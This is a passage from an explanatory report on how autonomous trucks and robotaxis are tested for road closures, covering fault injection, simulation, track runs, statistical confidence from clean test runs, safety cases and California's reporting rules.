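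Each run also has to continue for some time after the truck stops. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco had already stopped once before it dragged the pedestrian, so a test that ended at standstill would have counted as a pass. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) gives a similar example from a vehicle simulation. When the researchers delayed the signal from one sensor, the system coped for the first 120 seconds, but the engine speed went badly wrong between 175 and 375 seconds. With simultaneous faults in two sensors, the vehicle misbehaved from 170 to 300 seconds, apart from a brief recovery in the middle. A test that ended after two minutes would have missed both problems, and one that covered only the recovery would have missed the second.

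California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* adds some pass criteria for heavy trucks in the detour test. If an official detour exceeds the truck's height, length or weight limits, the manufacturer must ensure that the truck can park legally while somebody checks whether it can use the road. Remote staff may not choose an alternative using only a consumer map such as Google Maps. The police or road authorities may open an emergency route that would normally be illegal for such a truck, but the truck may use it only if it has to keep moving for safety, not to complete a delivery. A truck that used such a route just to reach the warehouse would fail the test, even if nothing went wrong. The operator can avoid this problem by including a legal route over the south bridge in the operational design domain from the start.

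### Fault injection

In fault injection, testers corrupt, delay or remove data or commands and observe how the system responds. Most studies inject faults into sensors, computers or low-level controls. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, injected them into route-level commands, which is closer to the truck's problem. In their simulator, faulty commands made a car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its fuel budget, often without risk of a collision. They ran each monitoring method 108 times.

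| What the monitor checks | Trips completed | Impossible trips detected | Restricted-area violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Driving safety only (a version of Simplex) | 44% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Whether the trip is on course now | 44% | 41% | 0.29 |
| Driving safety and whether the trip can still succeed | 73% | 59% | 0.15 |

The safety-only monitor scored zero because it never checks the route. The monitor in the third row detected 41% of the faults, but the number of successful trips did not increase, because it often intervened too late to save the trip. Similarly, the truck gains little from detecting the closure after it has passed the last junction where it can turn off. Even the best monitor left 27% of the trips incomplete.

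The system's own safety checks also need testing with injected faults. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a sign in California less than 2.5 seconds after its automated driving system shut down. A diagnostic check had wrongly flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the vehicle's position, according to the California State Assembly. Testers can look for such faults by adding tiny errors to the truck's position data and checking that it keeps driving.

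Writing faults by hand for hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the real driving computer receives simulated sensor data, takes an estimated 12 hours per type of fault. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a language model that does it in 10 minutes. The effect of a fault also depended on the driving scenario, so each fault needs to be tested in more than one scenario.

Fault injection doesn't show how often a fault will occur on the road, and it covers only faults that a person has thought of or a language model has generated.

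### Simulation and closed courses

A simulator can repeat a road closure thousands of times and let a truck fall into a gap without hurting anyone. The results depend on how well the simulated barriers, wet roads and people match real ones. Patel (2025), in *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver*, simulated a driver who doesn't respond when the car requests a takeover. The car is then supposed to continue with reduced functions, stay in its lane and stop at the side of the road. This simulation can test the car's response, but it can't measure how often real drivers fail to respond.

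*Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) lists ten yes-or-no questions for such a test, including whether the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. The answers are easy to compare between runs, but a "yes" doesn't show how far from a junction the car stopped. The truck's testers should also record where it stopped, how long it stood there and who couldn't get past.

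On a closed course, testers use the real truck, with its own brakes, tyres and sensors. Before manufacturers use public roads, California requires them to test under controlled conditions that resemble each operational design domain as closely as practicable. But a track has few kinds of road closure and no surprised drivers approaching from behind, and each run takes time to set up.

Track runs are therefore most useful for checking the simulator. Suppose the simulated truck recognises a plastic barrier at 50 m, just far enough away to stop from 20 m/s with the earlier braking figures. If the real truck recognises it only at 35 m, it will hit the barrier at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). A few track runs would expose this error, which would make thousands of simulated passes at 20 m/s worthless.

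### What 300 clean closures prove

Suppose the truck fails at a proportion $p$ of closures, and each test is independent of the others. The chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

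If the vehicle handles 300 test closures without a failure, the designer can claim a failure rate below about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 tests aren't enough to establish that. A failure raises the limit the designer can claim, so more tests are needed to reach a given target.

| Failures seen | Limit after 300 tests | Tests needed to support 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | About 475 |
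| 2 | 2.1% | About 630 |

A team that sees a failure at test 200 can't discard it and start counting again with the same software.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how many closures the fleet meets. The delivery fleet in the earlier example meets about one closed bridge a day, so at that rate a truck would drive onto a closed bridge roughly every 100 days. To support a claim of at most one failure in ten years, the designer would need about 11,000 tests without a failure, which would take a year and a half at 20 a day.

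Testing two safeguards separately takes far fewer tests than testing them together. Suppose the truck enters the bridge only if the feed wrongly lists it as open and the sensors also miss the barrier. After 300 tests of each safeguard without a failure, the designer can claim, with at least 90% confidence, that each fails less than 1% of the time and that both fail together less than 1 time in 10,000. The combined figure holds only if the two fail independently, and a storm that delays the road crew's report may also obscure the cameras' view. Some of the sensor tests should therefore take place in the weather that makes the feed unreliable.

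The tests also have to resemble the closures the fleet will encounter. If the 300 tests consist of 30 runs with each of ten barrier types, they support an upper limit of only about 10% on the failure rate for any one type. If all 300 used lit barriers in daylight, they don't show how the vehicles would respond to an unlit chain on a wet night. Repeating the same simulation 300 times counts as one test if the software does the same thing every time.

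### The safety case

A safety case combines such results into an argument that the vehicle is safe enough. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, is built around safety cases. Under California's definition, a safety case must make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Among other things, the manufacturer must describe the average and longest delays between vehicle and remote assistant, and how it tests its plans for responding to incidents.

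The argument starts with a claim, such as "the fleet enters a closed bridge less than once in ten years". The designer divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. One smaller claim might be that the city's feed lists 95% of closures before a truck arrives. That figure was correct when it was measured, but it may have dropped since then if the city cut its night staff.

UL 4600 therefore calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service and compared with a threshold set for each claim. In this example, the indicator is the share of closures that trucks discover on arrival. If it rises above 5%, the claim is false and the designer has to revise the argument, even if every truck has stopped safely so far. Counting accidents would give the designer no warning until a truck failed to stop.

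A manufacturer writes its own safety case and can select the evidence that suits it. The California DMV doesn't prescribe a standard, and it asks for a description of the evidence rather than all of it. It expects the manufacturer to keep refining the case while the system is in use, and it may consult outside experts. The case is still useful to a sceptical reader because each claim is specific enough to test.

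### California's reports as indicators

A designer can use the indicators in the reports that California introduced in 2026. Companies file these reports monthly for test vehicles and quarterly for vehicles in regular service.

| Report | What counts | What it can reveal about the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in an active lane, can't continue, and somebody has to retrieve or drive it | Whether it stops in dangerous places, and how long help takes |
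| Hard braking (test vehicles only) | The automation brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Whether it detects obstacles late or brakes for nothing |
| System failure | A malfunction leads a test driver or a driver on standby to take over | Which faults the automation can't handle |
| Distance | All miles in automated mode | How much driving the other figures refer to |

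A designer can use the details in each immobilisation report to set thresholds, such as no stop longer than ten minutes on a road faster than 50 km/h, and no stops at all on rail tracks or in the way of an emergency vehicle. In California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilization Reporting Template*, the entry for several vehicles stopping at once covers only vehicles from the same manufacturer that block a lane within 50 m of each other. A hundred cars that stopped across a city, as in Wuhan, could therefore appear as a hundred separate events.

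Cars that waited for an answer during the San Francisco blackout and then drove on wouldn't meet the definition of an immobilisation either. A designer should still count those stops, because they are an early sign that remote staff are overloaded.

For each hard-braking event, the company reports the object's distance, closing speed and type, or states that the system recognised no object. A rise in hard braking with no recognised object would suggest false alarms, which also injure people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found sudden braking was the most common cause of injury to test drivers.

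If the truck drives round a barrier and crosses the closed bridge without crashing, none of these reports will include the event, because the truck hasn't stopped, braked hard or malfunctioned. This is the most serious gap in the reports, since crossing a closed bridge is the failure that matters most for the truck. A police officer who sees it can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the department within 72 hours, but there may be no officer at the bridge. The designer needs a separate indicator that compares the trucks' recorded tracks with the city's closures afterwards.

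No immobilisation counts under the new rules appear to be public yet. For test vehicles, the duty to report began 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on adoption. Crash figures are a poor substitute. Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 by early October, and its car was stopped in 82 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The figure doesn't distinguish a car waiting at a red light from one stranded in a lane, so it can't show whether fallback stops are dangerous.

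The older figures are also hard to interpret, because until 2026 companies reported every "disengagement", including those in which a test driver switched off the automation as a precaution. According to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, the delivery company Nuro recorded 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025 (one every 646 miles), compared with 103 in 210,544 miles in 2024 (one every 2,044). Nuro's software may have got worse, but the company may also have tested on harder roads or told its drivers to be more careful. System-failure reports should avoid some of this confusion, although companies still have to decide what counts as a malfunction.

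Under another California law, from July 2028 the state will fine companies whose robotaxis block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and companies will have to report their response times, according to Moon (2026) in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

### Testing again after a software fix

When a truck fails a test, engineers usually change the software and repeat the test, but a few passes are weak evidence that the change worked. Suppose the truck missed 5% of barriers on wet nights before the change and detected 20 out of 20 after it. Even if the change did nothing, the truck would have a $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ chance of detecting all 20. The team would need 59 detections in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

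The change may also work only under the exact conditions of the failure. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes Foresee, a tool that finds near misses in simulated drives that had no failures, then slightly alters the conditions at those points. Many of the near misses then became failures. Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle can handle a closure a few metres further on or in slightly worse light.

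For the truck, the neighbouring conditions might include the type of barrier, the light, the rain, the truck's speed, its lane and the position of the signs. With five values for each, changing one condition at a time takes 24 extra tests, and changing two at a time takes another 240. Testing all 15,625 combinations is feasible only in simulation. A sensible minimum is to test all the single and paired changes and repeat a sample of them on the track.

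Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn of 2026, after a software fix that summer. According to CBS News, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations before it lifts the freeway ban. This is reasonable, because testing the cars only on the routes of the earlier incidents would not show whether they can recognise a new closure.

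The count towards the 300 clean closures must also restart with each new software version, unless the designer can show that the change doesn't affect how the truck detects or responds to closures. The simulated tests can be rerun overnight, but the track tests may take weeks, so the team will be tempted to skip them when only a few lines of code have changed. The repeated tests should include open bridges, because software that has become better at recognising barriers may also stop for an advertising board beside the road.
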